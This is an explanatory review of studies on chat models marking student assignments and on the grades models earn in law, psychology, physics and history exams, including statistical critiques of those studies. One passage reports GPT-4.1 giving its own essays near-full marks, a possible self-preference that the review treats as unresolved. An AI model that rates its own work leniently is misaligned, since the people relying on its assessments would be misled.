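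The problem was hard to fix. Warning the models about bunching didn't make any of them more accurate. Telling them how many assignments normally fall in each degree class helped Claude and Gemini by about half a mark but didn't help GPT. Giving them the university's full criteria helped none of them, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks compared with giving no criteria. Stretching the machine marks to match the spread of the human marks also magnified their errors.

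The best prompt varied across the three models and, for each model, across the three universities. Some of this variation may be chance, since the researchers had only 27 Cambridge assignments for comparing prompts. Even so, a prompt's success in one department is only weak evidence that it will work in another.

### Why a panel of models doesn't help much

A panel of models reduces error only if its members make different mistakes, and Corsi and colleagues found that the models often made the same ones. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between two models' errors, after allowing for the human mark, was 0.74 to 0.78. At each university, the average of the three models' marks was no more accurate than the best single model's.

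The effect on an answer worth 43, where the pass mark is 40, is easy to work out. If each of *k* markers has an error of *s* marks and their errors correlate at *r*, the error of their average is

*s*√(1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*r*).

If eleven markers each have an error of 6 marks and their errors are independent, the average of their marks has an error of 1.8 and passes the answer 95% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.76, the average has an error of 5.3 and passes the answer only 71% of the time, compared with 69% for a single marker.

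This calculation may be too pessimistic, because some of the shared error may be in the staff's marks. If staff gave an assignment the wrong mark, three accurate models would all appear to err in the same direction. But agreement among the models was still a poor guide to accuracy, since they agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with staff least.

### Style and length

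A machine marker might reach a reasonable mark by rewarding the wrong things. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as vocabulary range, sentence complexity, spelling errors and word count. The averaged machine marks correlated reliably with 20 of these features, and the human marks with only 5. Assignments with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the machine but not from the human markers.

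The contrast between 20 and 5 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because noise weakens correlations, and averaging reduces it in the three models' marks but not in the single human mark. But the pattern also held for each model separately. Summary measures of the language, together with the university, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks and 11% of the variation in human marks. Nottingham was an exception: the machine marks there had the stronger correlation for only 14 of the 33 features.

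A marker that rewards complex sentences will tend to overrate a chat model's answer that describes a theory elegantly and never evaluates it.

The evidence on length is less worrying. In the psychology assignments, length and density of information predicted both human and machine marks. Lin found that longer answers to a question tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, but this is probably because they covered more of what it asked for, not because of a bias towards length. The two models that wrote the answers got almost the same average score, even though Claude Sonnet 5 wrote more than twice as much as GPT-5.6 Luna.

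### Physics questions and physics essays

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared different kinds of physics work. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked structured questions, where an answer is usually a calculation, a derivation or a short explanation. They also marked short essays on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

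On 771 university exam questions, the rank correlation between the models' marks and human marks was between 0.61 and 0.69, even though the models had no solutions. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, it was between 0.72 and 0.85 without solutions and between 0.82 and 0.89 with them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers, and Yeadon and colleagues warn that students' answers might be harder for a machine to mark.

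The essays came in 55 scripts of five essays each, some by students and some by AI. Five people marked every script. The average rank correlation between their marks was 0.054, so one marker's ordering of the scripts was almost no help in predicting another's. The models did no better. In the table, the human row compares human markers with one another, and the last two columns of the machine rows compare the models' average mark with the average human mark.

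| Marker | Mean mark | Standard deviation | Average difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| Machines, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Machines, marking guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Machines, guidance and graded examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The chat models marked harshly and erratically until they were given graded examples, which seem to have brought their marks closer to the human average than human markers' marks are to each other. The examples taught the models roughly where marks usually fall, but did not make them any better at telling good scripts from bad.

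Yeadon and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which five essays deserve marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same marks in reverse order gets the average and the spread exactly right, but the rank correlation is −1.

The same numbers show why a small average error can be misleading. The reversed marks are wrong by 4.8 on average, while a marker who gave every essay 16 without reading any of them would be wrong by only 2.4. Similarly, when given graded examples, the models moved their marks towards the middle of the human range, which reduced the error but left their ranking of the essays as poor as before.

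It would be unfair to conclude that the models can't judge physics essays, because the human marks were too noisy to test them. If two markers correlate at *r*, the average of *k* such markers has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With five markers and a correlation of 0.054 between them, the reliability of their average mark is about 0.22. Even a perfect judge of essays could expect a correlation with that average of only √0.22, or about 0.47. The models fell well short of this, but with 55 scripts, each of their correlations has a margin of error of about 0.26 either way. Marks from people who agree this little can't show whether a model can tell which essays are better.

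### More favourable results

Fox and colleagues had a much better human benchmark. They collected 32,534 answers to mock GCSE questions (GCSEs are exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16), and two examiners had marked each answer independently. The best model in each subject agreed with the examiners more closely than they agreed with each other. In English, the weighted kappa was 0.75 between the model and the examiners, and 0.65 between the examiners themselves. The figures were 0.86 and 0.84 in maths, and 0.74 and 0.69 in science.

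A chat model can agree with two examiners more than they agree with each other if it marks more consistently than they do. Suppose each examiner's mark is a shared standard plus an independent error. If the two examiners' marks correlate at 0.65, someone who applied the standard perfectly would correlate with each of them at √0.65, or about 0.81. Kappa isn't quite a correlation, but the English result of 0.75 is what one would expect from a marker that is closer to the shared standard than a typical examiner but doesn't match it perfectly.

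All three researchers work for Medly AI, and the answers come from the company's own mock exams. The English results are based on 899 answers to only eight questions. Still, models of all sizes reached the examiners' level in English, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the one that happened to score best.

The Estonian results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion. Karjus and colleagues had older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, grade trial exam essays by 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade students. Two people had graded each essay, with a maximum score of 27 points. The models' average error was 2.7 to 4.2 points in ninth grade and 3.4 to 5.0 in twelfth, where essays have to be longer and argue in more depth. GPT-4.1 gave the twelfth-grade essays 4.7 points too many on average, and telling it to be less lenient reduced this only to 4.3.

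In the researchers' own data, only 46% to 68% of the models' total scores fell within the range of human scores in ninth grade, and 36% to 55% in twelfth. This contradicts their conclusion that the models always stayed within that range. They also measured only how far the models' scores were from the human ones, not whether the models ranked the essays in the right order, which is the weakness shown by the physics example.

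Some models mark generously, as GPT-4.1 did, but others mark harshly. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes another study that found generous marking. However, the models that marked the British psychology assignments were slightly harsh on average, and most of those that marked the physics essays were very harsh. A researcher has to check whether a model marks the answers in question harshly or generously before correcting its marks.

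Law exams produced the highest agreement between model and human grades. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had a model regrade final exams in four subjects from leading American law schools. The model was GPT-5 (University of Minnesota Law School, *Dan Schwarcz*, 2026). With a detailed rubric, its grades correlated with the professors' at up to 0.93. This agreement was sometimes close to the agreement between a professor's original grades and the grades the same professor gave when regrading the exams later (University of Chicago Law School, *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*).

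The figure of 0.93 is the best result, not a typical one, and it doesn't show that the grades were right. "There isn't an objective grade," Eric Posner, one of the researchers, told the University of Chicago Law School. A detailed rubric brings the model's grading closer to one professor's approach, which another professor might not share. Schwarcz, a co-author, advises colleagues to do their own grading first and then use AI to look for discrepancies.

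Lin tested whether the choice of marking model affects the scores. The 24 questions came from Taiwanese national exams and covered subjects from mathematics to Chinese composition. Two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and graded all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the markers explained 0.2%. Six more markers, based on the strongest models in the same two families, gave almost the same scores.

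No person marked any of these answers, but Lin did check the two ends of the scale. Every blank answer sheet got zero, and the official answers got 99% of the marks on average. This suggests that the model can mark very bad and very good answers, but the answers in between are harder to mark.

### What could explain the difference

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the marker has something definite to compare the answer with. Lin removed parts of the guidance for twelve of the questions and had the same answers graded again. The markers agreed as well as before when they lacked the detailed criteria but still had the official answer, where there was one. When the official answer was also removed, their reliability fell from 0.89 to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. Marking worsened least on questions that the marker could solve itself, such as one in mathematics.

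This also helps explain why detailed guidance worked for the law exams but not for psychology. A rubric for one law exam can list the issues an answer should raise, whereas the psychology criteria described work at each grade level in general terms and were the same for every assignment.

Prompts that ask a candidate to evaluate or argue usually have more than one good answer, so giving the marker a reference answer can make the marking worse as well as better. Yeadon and colleagues gave chat models deliberately wrong solutions to mark from, such as one with a plus sign changed to a minus. The error in the models' average mark rose from 13% of the available marks with no solution to 32% with a wrong one. In five cases, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks. Models can also mark too literally without a false solution. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre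 football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The official answer was 9.4 yards, and all five models rejected 9.361.

If a machine marker rejects 9.361 because the answer key gives 9.4, it may well reject a good defence of the mayor's claim because the sample answer is critical of that claim. A tester could give the marker several acceptable answers with different conclusions, and check that it passes a strong case for each side.

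The range of quality among the answers matters too, because it is much easier to put an excellent essay above a terrible one than to rank two decent ones. Fox and colleagues chose answers from across the full range of attainment, whereas the Nottingham assignments and the physics essays were much more alike. Whatever guidance Lin's markers had, they placed the six essays on each question within 4% of full marks of one another. The essays may really have been that similar, or the markers may have been unable to tell good prose from bad. Only human markers could show which.

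The finding that the choice of marker barely matters is also compatible with the shared errors in the psychology study. If all models bunch their marks together and give higher marks for complex sentences, their marks will agree because they make the same errors. Lin's 0.2% is therefore good evidence that the marks are consistent, but not that they are correct.

A machine marker for a critical-thinking test therefore needs to be checked on the test's actual prompts. A researcher can have several people mark a sample of the answers, including some near the pass level, and compare the machine's ranking, pass decisions and average mark with theirs. Corsi and colleagues advise repeating such checks whenever the model changes. A researcher can also send a person the answers on which several models disagree, which takes less work but helps only on some tasks. On the school and textbook physics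 questions, the 20% of answers with the widest disagreement contained 59% of the total error. On the essays, this method did worse than picking scripts at random.

### When a model marks a model's answer

Chat models used as markers may also favour their own work. In Estonia, Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 twelfth-grade essays and then grade them. It gave 19 of them full marks and the other one 26 out of 27. It gave students' essays an average of 18.2, and no student got full marks from both human graders.

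This may be favouritism, or the essays may have met the grading criteria unusually well because the writing prompt included those criteria, rewritten as advice. No human or other model graded these essays, so there is no way to tell whether the marker was biased or the essays were good. The same problem arises whenever a model assesses its own answers, as ChatGPT did in Susnjak (2022).

Lin used a better design, in which models from two families graded each other's answers as well as their own. The markers based on GPT-5.6 Luna scored Claude's answers higher than Luna's by about 1% of full marks, and the gap was smaller for the Claude markers. These results show no sign of self-preference, at least when the marker has guidance to follow. But most of the questions had an official answer, so marking them left less room for taste than marking essays would.

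On the physics essays, the human markers gave student and AI work almost identical averages, 66.2 and 66.4, but the machine markers marked the AI essays down in nearly all conditions. Without guidance or with guidance alone, their marks for the AI essays were also further from the human marks. The machines were mostly not marking their own work, so this is evidence about how they treat AI-written text in general.

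A machine marker's bias for or against AI-written essays would spoil a comparison between a chat model and students. If it gave AI-written essays lower marks than they deserved, for example, the chat model would look worse than students whose work was equally good. To check for this bias, researchers need to have people mark a sample of both kinds of essay without knowing who wrote them, then test whether the gap between the machine's marks and the human marks is the same for each kind.

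## What marks chat models have received

The longest series of human-marked results comes from law schools. A typical law exam question tests analysis. It describes an invented event, perhaps an accident, and the candidate has to find the legal problems, apply the right rules to the facts and judge who would probably win.

### Minnesota: four passes near the bottom of the class

In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (2023), Choi, Hickman and colleagues tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT on the final exams for four courses at the University of Minnesota Law School. Together, the exams had 12 essay questions and 95 multiple-choice questions. For three of the courses, one researcher pasted in the questions with standard prompts, and a colleague graded ChatGPT's paper blind among the students' papers. The Taxation exam was entirely multiple-choice, so it didn't need blind grading.

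| Course | Questions | Grade | Place in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | Essay and multiple-choice | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | Essay | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | Multiple-choice | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | Essay and multiple-choice | C− | 75th of 75 |

ChatGPT ranked last in its Torts class but still passed. The four courses were graded on a curve that averaged about a B+ and didn't require any grade below a B, and teachers at the school rarely give a D or an F. A pass there therefore shows very little about the quality of an answer, and class rank is more informative. ChatGPT was also ranked against strong students, since 99% of the school's 2022 graduates passed the bar exam on their first attempt.

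ChatGPT did better on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions, but its essay answers were still, on average, at the 17th percentile of the class. It summarised legal rules accurately, including a notoriously difficult one about employee benefits, but often failed to apply them. In one Torts answer, it wrote that liability would depend on whether the defendant had caused the injury, but didn't consider whether the facts suggested this. On a Constitutional Law question that required students to spot the issues in a story, it clearly identified one out of five. In the exam boards' terms, ChatGPT could explain but struggled to analyse. It also sometimes did not say which reading of ambiguous facts was the most plausible, which is the kind of judgement an "evaluate" question requires.

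The grading was meant to be blind, but at least two of the three graders told Choi they had a hunch about which papers were ChatGPT's, and Business Insider reported that they were right. ChatGPT's papers had perfect grammar and were more repetitive than the students'.

### Maryland: from a D to an A+

Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues at the University of Maryland's law school have run similar tests on newer models, grading them on the same curve as their students. In late 2023, they found that GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned grades between B+ and D. In spring 2025, they gave eight finals to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. It got three A+s, one A, one A−, two B+s and a B, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*.

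The researchers could explain two of o3's lower grades. The B was in Administrative Law, and o3's training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a central case in the course. In Secured Transactions, the researchers had forgotten to give o3 an important part of the exam instructions. Neither grade is good evidence of weak reasoning. A university should assume that a student would avoid both problems by telling the model about the new case and pasting in all the instructions.

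On a third exam, o3 did slightly worse when given the professor's full class notes, about 70,000 words, than without them. One exam isn't enough to tell whether notes generally lower marks, but the result suggests that supplying more course material doesn't automatically raise them.

The 2025 grading was not truly blind. For the next round, the researchers planned to tell the model to make occasional spelling mistakes and have the registrar paste its answers into the normal exam software, so they could not tell which answers were the model's.

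In spring 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, set to its highest level of reasoning. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists its grades as two A+s, three As, "two As" and a B+. The second pair must be a misprint, presumably for A−. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, a B is worth 3, and each plus or minus changes the grade by a third of a point, the averages are:

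| Model | A+ | A | A− | B+ | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, spring 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.92 |

If the doubtful pair were really As, GPT-5.5's average would be 4.0.

### Has progress stopped?

Blair-Stanek and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse, and suggested that progress on law exams might have plateaued. GPT-5.5's plain average was slightly higher. The argument that it did worse depends on discounting the two grades that the researchers could explain, which raises o3's average to 4.0.

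This adjustment is reasonable because GPT-5.5 presumably had neither handicap. But leaving out two of o3's exams amounts to assuming that it would have averaged an A on them without the handicaps, and it means comparing six exams for o3 with eight for GPT-5.5. Leaving out the same two courses for both models would be fairer.

In any case, eight exams are too few to detect a plateau. The standard deviation of the grades was 0.53 points for o3 and 0.35 for GPT-5.5, so the standard error of the difference between their averages is

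√(0.53²/8 + 0.35²/8) ≈ 0.22.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.125 points higher than o3. A 95% range for the true difference runs from about 0.3 points in o3's favour to about 0.6 in GPT-5.5's, so the results are compatible with a small decline, no change or an improvement of more than a whole grade step. The researchers would need nearly 30 exams for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of one step, such as from A− to A. They acknowledge that the apparent plateau may be noise.

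Grading errors add to this noise. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which covers Thai bar exam essays, one rater gave three disputed answers 1 or 2 marks each, while two others gave them 6 to 8.

The grading scale also hides some progress because it stops at A+, so an answer slightly better than the best student's gets the same grade as one that is far better. But this can't be the main reason for GPT-5.5's modest gain, because six of its eight grades were below A+.

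The curve may matter more, because a model has to improve just to keep its grade if students write better answers each year. Professors may also reward answers that draw on what they taught. At Minnesota, ChatGPT lost marks in Constitutional Law for raising prominent topics in the subject that the course didn't cover, and a stronger model could make the same mistake.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also point to signs of a plateau on other legal tests, such as LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks that researchers can score automatically. In Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), the top three models in October scored between 88.3% and 88.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored no higher than Claude Fable 5. Scores on a test with an answer key can stall because the models have stopped improving, or because many of the remaining questions have doubtful answers. Neither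 would show that the models' essays had stopped improving.

Only two of GPT-5.5's eight Maryland grades were A+s, which is evidence against the stronger claim that it is far better than any student at law exams. If it were, and the professors recognised this, it should have got more A+s.

### Reading: markers who knew nothing of the test

Scarfe and colleagues ran a stricter test of blind marking in psychology at Reading, where the markers didn't know that an experiment was taking place. In summer 2023, the researchers submitted 63 papers written by GPT-4 to five undergraduate modules, alongside 1,134 from students. They used one standard prompt for short answers and another for essays. They removed reference lists and added some formatting but made no other changes to the text, and they didn't discard any answers.

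On average, GPT-4's papers scored a little more than five marks above the students', or just over half a degree class. Only 16% of the students' papers scored higher than the median GPT-4 paper on the same module. These comparisons leave out four GPT-4 papers that markers flagged for possible misconduct or poor academic practice.

The results are less informative about essays, which made up only 17 of the 63 papers. The other 46 consisted of short answers of up to 200 words each. In the second-year essay exam, GPT-4's 14 papers scored clearly higher than the students'. In the final-year exam, its three papers scored lower. Scarfe and colleagues mention that GPT-4 may struggle with more abstract reasoning, but they are rightly wary of relying on three essays. GPT-4 also needed help with one of the three. Students had to choose an object they thought was well designed, and the researchers chose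 a revolving door for GPT-4.

Those three essays have a large effect on one of the study's main figures. The researchers repeatedly drew random sets of student papers, equal in number to GPT-4's, and found that GPT-4 had the higher median mark 83.4% of the time. It did so in almost every draw in four modules, but in only 19% of draws in the final-year module. The overall figure appears to be a simple average of the five modules, so the three final-year essays count for as much as 16 papers from a first-year exam.

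GPT-4's advantage over students working alone may have been even greater, because students took the exams at home and could have used AI despite the ban. Students could also choose their questions, while the researchers assigned GPT-4's by rotation.

### Stockholm: markers who expected AI

In *Hello GPT! Goodbye home examination?* (Farazouli, Cerratto-Pargman and colleagues, 2024), 24 university teachers from four departments in the humanities and social sciences marked answers to home exam questions without knowing whether students or ChatGPT had written them. The share of ChatGPT's answers that passed ranged from 37.5% in education to 85.7% in philosophy (Stockholm University, *Hello GPT! Goodbye home examination?*, 2023).

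These percentages don't show that ChatGPT was better at philosophy than at education. They match 3 passes out of 8 and 6 out of 7, which suggests that each department marked very few answers. If those were the numbers, a gap this large could easily be due to chance. The exams and teachers also differed.

The teachers praised ChatGPT's language but criticised how it argued, how it used references and how little its answers related to the course and its reading list. ChatGPT showed similar weaknesses at Minnesota, where it wrote clearly but often missed what the question was about.

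Unlike the markers at Reading, these teachers knew that some of the answers might be ChatGPT's. They suspected between 14% and 23% of its answers, whereas the Reading markers flagged about 6% of GPT-4's papers for any reason. Virtually all the Reading markers knew that AI threatened their exams, and some had run questions through ChatGPT to compare the results with suspicious answers, but they did not know that the papers they were marking might include fakes.

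The expectation also changed how the Stockholm teachers marked. They said they assessed differently than usual, and they tended to mark down students' answers, especially for flaws in structure and style. Several suspected that a chatbot had written a student's answer. Suspicion can therefore distort a comparison even when the marking is blind. If it makes teachers penalise students' rougher writing, ChatGPT looks better relative to students than it would in an ordinary exam, even if its own marks are also lower.

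To measure this effect, researchers would have to give the same answers to two groups of markers and warn only one group about AI. Comparing the Stockholm and Reading results can't isolate it, because the subjects, questions and models also differed.

### Lancaster: prompting until the answer passes

In *The Integrity of Psychology Assessments in the AI Age*, Ivory, Finnerty and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT could pass an entire degree. In June and July 2024, they used it to answer all 40 coursework assessments from Lancaster University's three-year psychology degree. They left out supervised exams and dissertations. They mostly used GPT-3.5, already an old model, and switched to GPT-4o when they needed to upload a document.

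They used up to three levels of prompting:

- Basic: one prompt with the title, word count, type of assignment and year of study, plus a second prompt if the answer had no references. This took about five minutes.
- Intermediate: separate prompts for each part of the assignment, with revisions until the answer seemed good enough to pass. This usually took 5 to 20 minutes.
- Advanced: uploaded documents and detailed instructions, for up to an hour.

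ChatGPT passed 36 of the 40 assessments. Only one of the five essays passed with basic prompting, but all five passed with intermediate prompting.

The two researchers who wrote the prompts also decided what passed, so they knew that every answer was ChatGPT's. At the intermediate level, they could keep revising until they were satisfied, whereas a weak student might stop too early. The results therefore don't show that a few extra prompts made ChatGPT's essays five times as good. On the other hand, GPT-3.5 was a weak model even in 2024, so a student with a better one would have needed less help.

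The standard for a pass was also modest. The researchers read the answers quickly and gave no marks. They described many of the essays' arguments as very basic but generally sound, with too few references and little critical thinking. Such an essay can pass under descriptors like the one for 40–49% that Kenny applied to the crochet pattern.

When ChatGPT failed, it was often because it lacked the material it needed. Asked to review a research paper without having the file, it reviewed a paper that didn't exist. When the researchers uploaded a real paper, its review passed, even though it gave the number of participants as 378 instead of 329. ChatGPT failed tasks that required posters or slides because it couldn't yet produce them, though it wrote text that a student could have pasted in. Newer versions can also make the files.

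One task asked students to invent a religion based on psychological theory. ChatGPT invented the same religion, Harmonia, in five attempts across different prompts and user accounts. One of the researchers had also seen it in a real student's submission. A marker who read only one of these answers might have found it original.

### Waterford: what "5 out of 21" means

In Duane (2024), *Can Artificial Intelligence Complete My Assessment?*, business students at South East Technological University in Waterford, Ireland, prompted AI to complete past assessments, including essays, reports and spreadsheet analysis. They worked in two sessions, in April and September 2023, and aimed to pass without being caught by AI-detection software. The academics who had set the assessments marked 21 of the results with the original mark schemes.

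The main result is that 5 of the 21 answers passed and also got a low score from the detector. Their marks ranged from 40% to 60%. A sixth answer got a low detector score but failed with a mark of 32%. Duane gives no individual marks for the other 15, which the detector had flagged, but notes that no spreadsheet analysis passed. The true pass rate could therefore be much higher than 24%, so that figure should not be compared with Lancaster's 36 out of 40.

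The students also had two hours for work that normally takes several weeks, so the test probably underestimates what a student determined to cheat could achieve. The academics did not see the detector's scores, but they had volunteered their assessments for the project and presumably knew they were marking AI-assisted work.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Model | Students for comparison | What markers knew | Result |
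|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, law | ChatGPT, December 2022 | Yes | Blind, but at least two guessed | C+ on average |
| Maryland, law | o3, 2025 | Yes | Not truly blind | B to A+ |
| Stockholm, humanities and social sciences | ChatGPT | Yes | Blind, but expecting AI | 37.5% to 85.7% passed |
| Reading, psychology | GPT-4, 2023 | Yes | Unaware of the test | Half a degree class above students |
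| Lancaster, psychology | Mostly GPT-3.5, 2024 | No | Not blind | 36 of 40 passed |
| Waterford, business | AI tools, 2023 | No | Presumably knew | 5 of 21 passed and evaded detection |

The best evidence about the effect of the model comes from Maryland, where the subject and the law school stayed the same. Over three semesters, the range of grades rose from D–B+ to B–A+. Knowing which paper was the model's could have biased the professors, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

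Marks also depend heavily on the task. In a study that Ivory and colleagues cite, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT across 32 university courses and found that it did as well as or better than students in 38% of cases. It was stronger on structured and factual tasks than on creative or complex analytical ones. A researcher who had tested only a few of those courses could have reported much better or much worse results, depending on which ones they chose.

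Requirements for sources explain some of the variation in marks. The Reading exams encouraged citations in the text but didn't require a reference list, which made it harder for markers to notice an invented source. At Minnesota, only the Constitutional Law exam required sources, and the researchers told ChatGPT which cases it could use. Teachers in Stockholm expected answers to use the course literature, and they counted references among ChatGPT's weaknesses. This weakness depends on the model's access to the course literature as well as its ability, and students can now upload it to many chat models.

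The effect of prompting is harder to separate from the other causes. Lancaster's results suggest it matters for a weak model, but GPT-4 scored higher than most students at Reading with one plain instruction. The studies also don't show how much lower the marks would have been if markers had checked every reference. The academics in Waterford said they didn't have time to check them all.

### Which comparisons with students are fair

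The Reading study provides the fairest comparison for a university that wants to know whether its exams are vulnerable, because the same markers graded both groups' answers in the usual way and nothing prompted them to look for AI.

Few students are likely to have used ChatGPT in the Minnesota exams, because it was only weeks old at the time. This makes the Minnesota results better suited to comparing a model with people working alone. But the model tested is now four years old, and the students were unusually able.

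In a newer experiment, reported in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind that students ask about contract law, then judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. According to UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, the models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, and the professors were choosing the answer that would most help a student.

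This is a fair test of short explanations for students, but not of who knows more law or reasons better about it, although some of the questions required judgement about policy or new facts. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* explains that the professors answered questions they hadn't written and were told to be brief and generally to do no further research, which was meant to imitate a conversation during office hours. A professor with an afternoon to prepare might do much better, and even under these conditions the best instructor performed about as well as the models.

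Lancaster and Waterford had no student answers for comparison, so they can show only whether an answer would pass.

### The current level

In law, the most recent marks from human graders place a good chat model at the level of an A student. In spring 2026, professors graded GPT-5.5 against their own students on eight finals, and its lowest grade was a B+. Companies have since released newer models, including Gemini 4, so these grades are more likely to understate the current level than overstate it.

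In other subjects, the blind studies described here are older, and a current model would probably do better than they suggest. In 2023, GPT-4 already outscored the typical psychology student on most of the Reading modules. A university should now assume that a student can pass almost any unsupervised essay or short-answer exam with a model's answer if the student can give the model the materials the task requires, though that answer may not be the best in the class. Long final-year essays are the main uncertainty, because the only blind evidence on them here comes from three psychology essays GPT-4 wrote in 2023.

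## Whether a high mark shows that the answer was reasoned

When a chat model gets an A on a law final, many people conclude that it must have reasoned its way to the answer. Their argument runs like this:

1. The answer met the criteria for evaluation.
2. An answer can meet those criteria only if its writer evaluated.
3. So the model evaluated.

This is the explanation step in the chain from a mark to a claim about critical thinking. The first premise depends on the marking, and it is often true for a good model's answer. The second is harder to defend because a single counterexample refutes it, and a student who memorises a revision guide's verdict on schema theory is one.

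A weaker version survives: answers that meet the criteria *usually* come from writers who evaluated. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the value of a high mark:

odds of reasoning after the mark = odds before the mark × P(high mark | reasoning) / P(high mark | no reasoning).

Suppose 90% of reasoned answers get a high mark. If only 10% of unreasoned answers do, a high mark multiplies the odds that an answer was reasoned by 9. If 80% of unreasoned answers do, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.1, so the mark is almost no evidence of reasoning. With a chat model, the share of unreasoned answers that get a high mark may well be large, because the prompt may have been in the training data, a stock argument may fit, or good prose may hide a gap in the reasoning.

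### The Polish history exam

A test on Polish exam papers suggests that a good essay mark can depend little on the writer's conclusion. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the 2023, 2024 and 2025 history papers from the *Matura*, Poland's school-leaving exam. Each paper ends with an essay of at least 600 words, worth 15 of the 60 points. Students choose one of three topics, but the models wrote on all three, three times each, for a total of 27 essays per model across the three years.

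Students averaged 44.1% on the whole exam, and every model scored at or above the 94th percentile. Seven of the eight models averaged more than 14.7 out of 15 on their essays.

Some topics contained a thesis that candidates should have opposed or accepted only in part. One such thesis was that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century, to which a candidate might reply that the Swedish invasion of the 1650s did more damage. GPT-5.4 supported the thesis in 66.7% of its essays on these topics. Across all the models, essays with the wrong stance averaged 14.68 points and those with the right stance averaged 14.69.

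The percentages for every model are multiples of one ninth, which suggests nine essays per model, probably three attempts at each of three topics. On that assumption, the numbers of essays are:

| Model | Opposed the thesis | Partly agreed | Supported it | Average mark, all 27 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 3 | 1 | 15.0 |
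| Grok 4.20 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 2 | 3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14.9 |

GPT-5.4's two-thirds is therefore probably six of nine essays. Even if those essays were independent, the 95% range would be about 30% to 93%. Attempts at the same topic are unlikely to be independent. A model that agreed every time on just two topics would produce the same figure.

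Trzoss and colleagues don't say who decided which stance each topic called for. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 have identical rows in the table but different overall stance scores, so partial agreement may have been the right answer on some topics. Trzoss and colleagues also don't say who first marked the essays, only that the marks followed the exam board's guidelines and were checked by one experienced examiner trained by the board. They don't mention blind marking.

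Even with these gaps, an essay's mark gave almost no indication of its verdict. GPT-5.4 lost four points across its 27 essays, so the six that took the wrong stance lost at most four points in total. GPT-4o got the lowest essay marks of any model, but only Claude Sonnet 3.7 opposed the thesis more often.

Trzoss and colleagues found that an essay can get nearly full marks while accepting a claim that the candidate should have challenged, even though challenging such claims is a large part of what "evaluate" means in an exam task. They conclude that the essay tasks reward fluent text over real historical thinking, but their data don't quite show that. They didn't compare fluent essays with clumsy ones. A writer can also weigh the evidence carefully and still reach the wrong verdict, and many history teachers would give a high mark to a well-supported case for a view they reject.

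Weak answers were more likely to lose marks on the short questions. The models got zero on 215 of 2,688 attempts, and the three hardest questions all required a definite verdict. One asked which of two fragments of a chronicle described later events. Six of the eight models got it wrong every time because, according to Trzoss and colleagues, they compared the contents of the fragments and ignored the context in which the author wrote. GPT-5.4 was one of the two that got it right, so a general inability to reason about sources can't explain its support for weak theses.

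### Prompts the model has met before

The Polish papers and their official answers are online, so any of the eight models may have trained on them. The results don't look like simple memorisation, though, because the models' average was lowest on the 2023 paper, which had been online longest. They averaged 88% on it, compared with 93% on the 2024 paper and 89% on the 2025 one.

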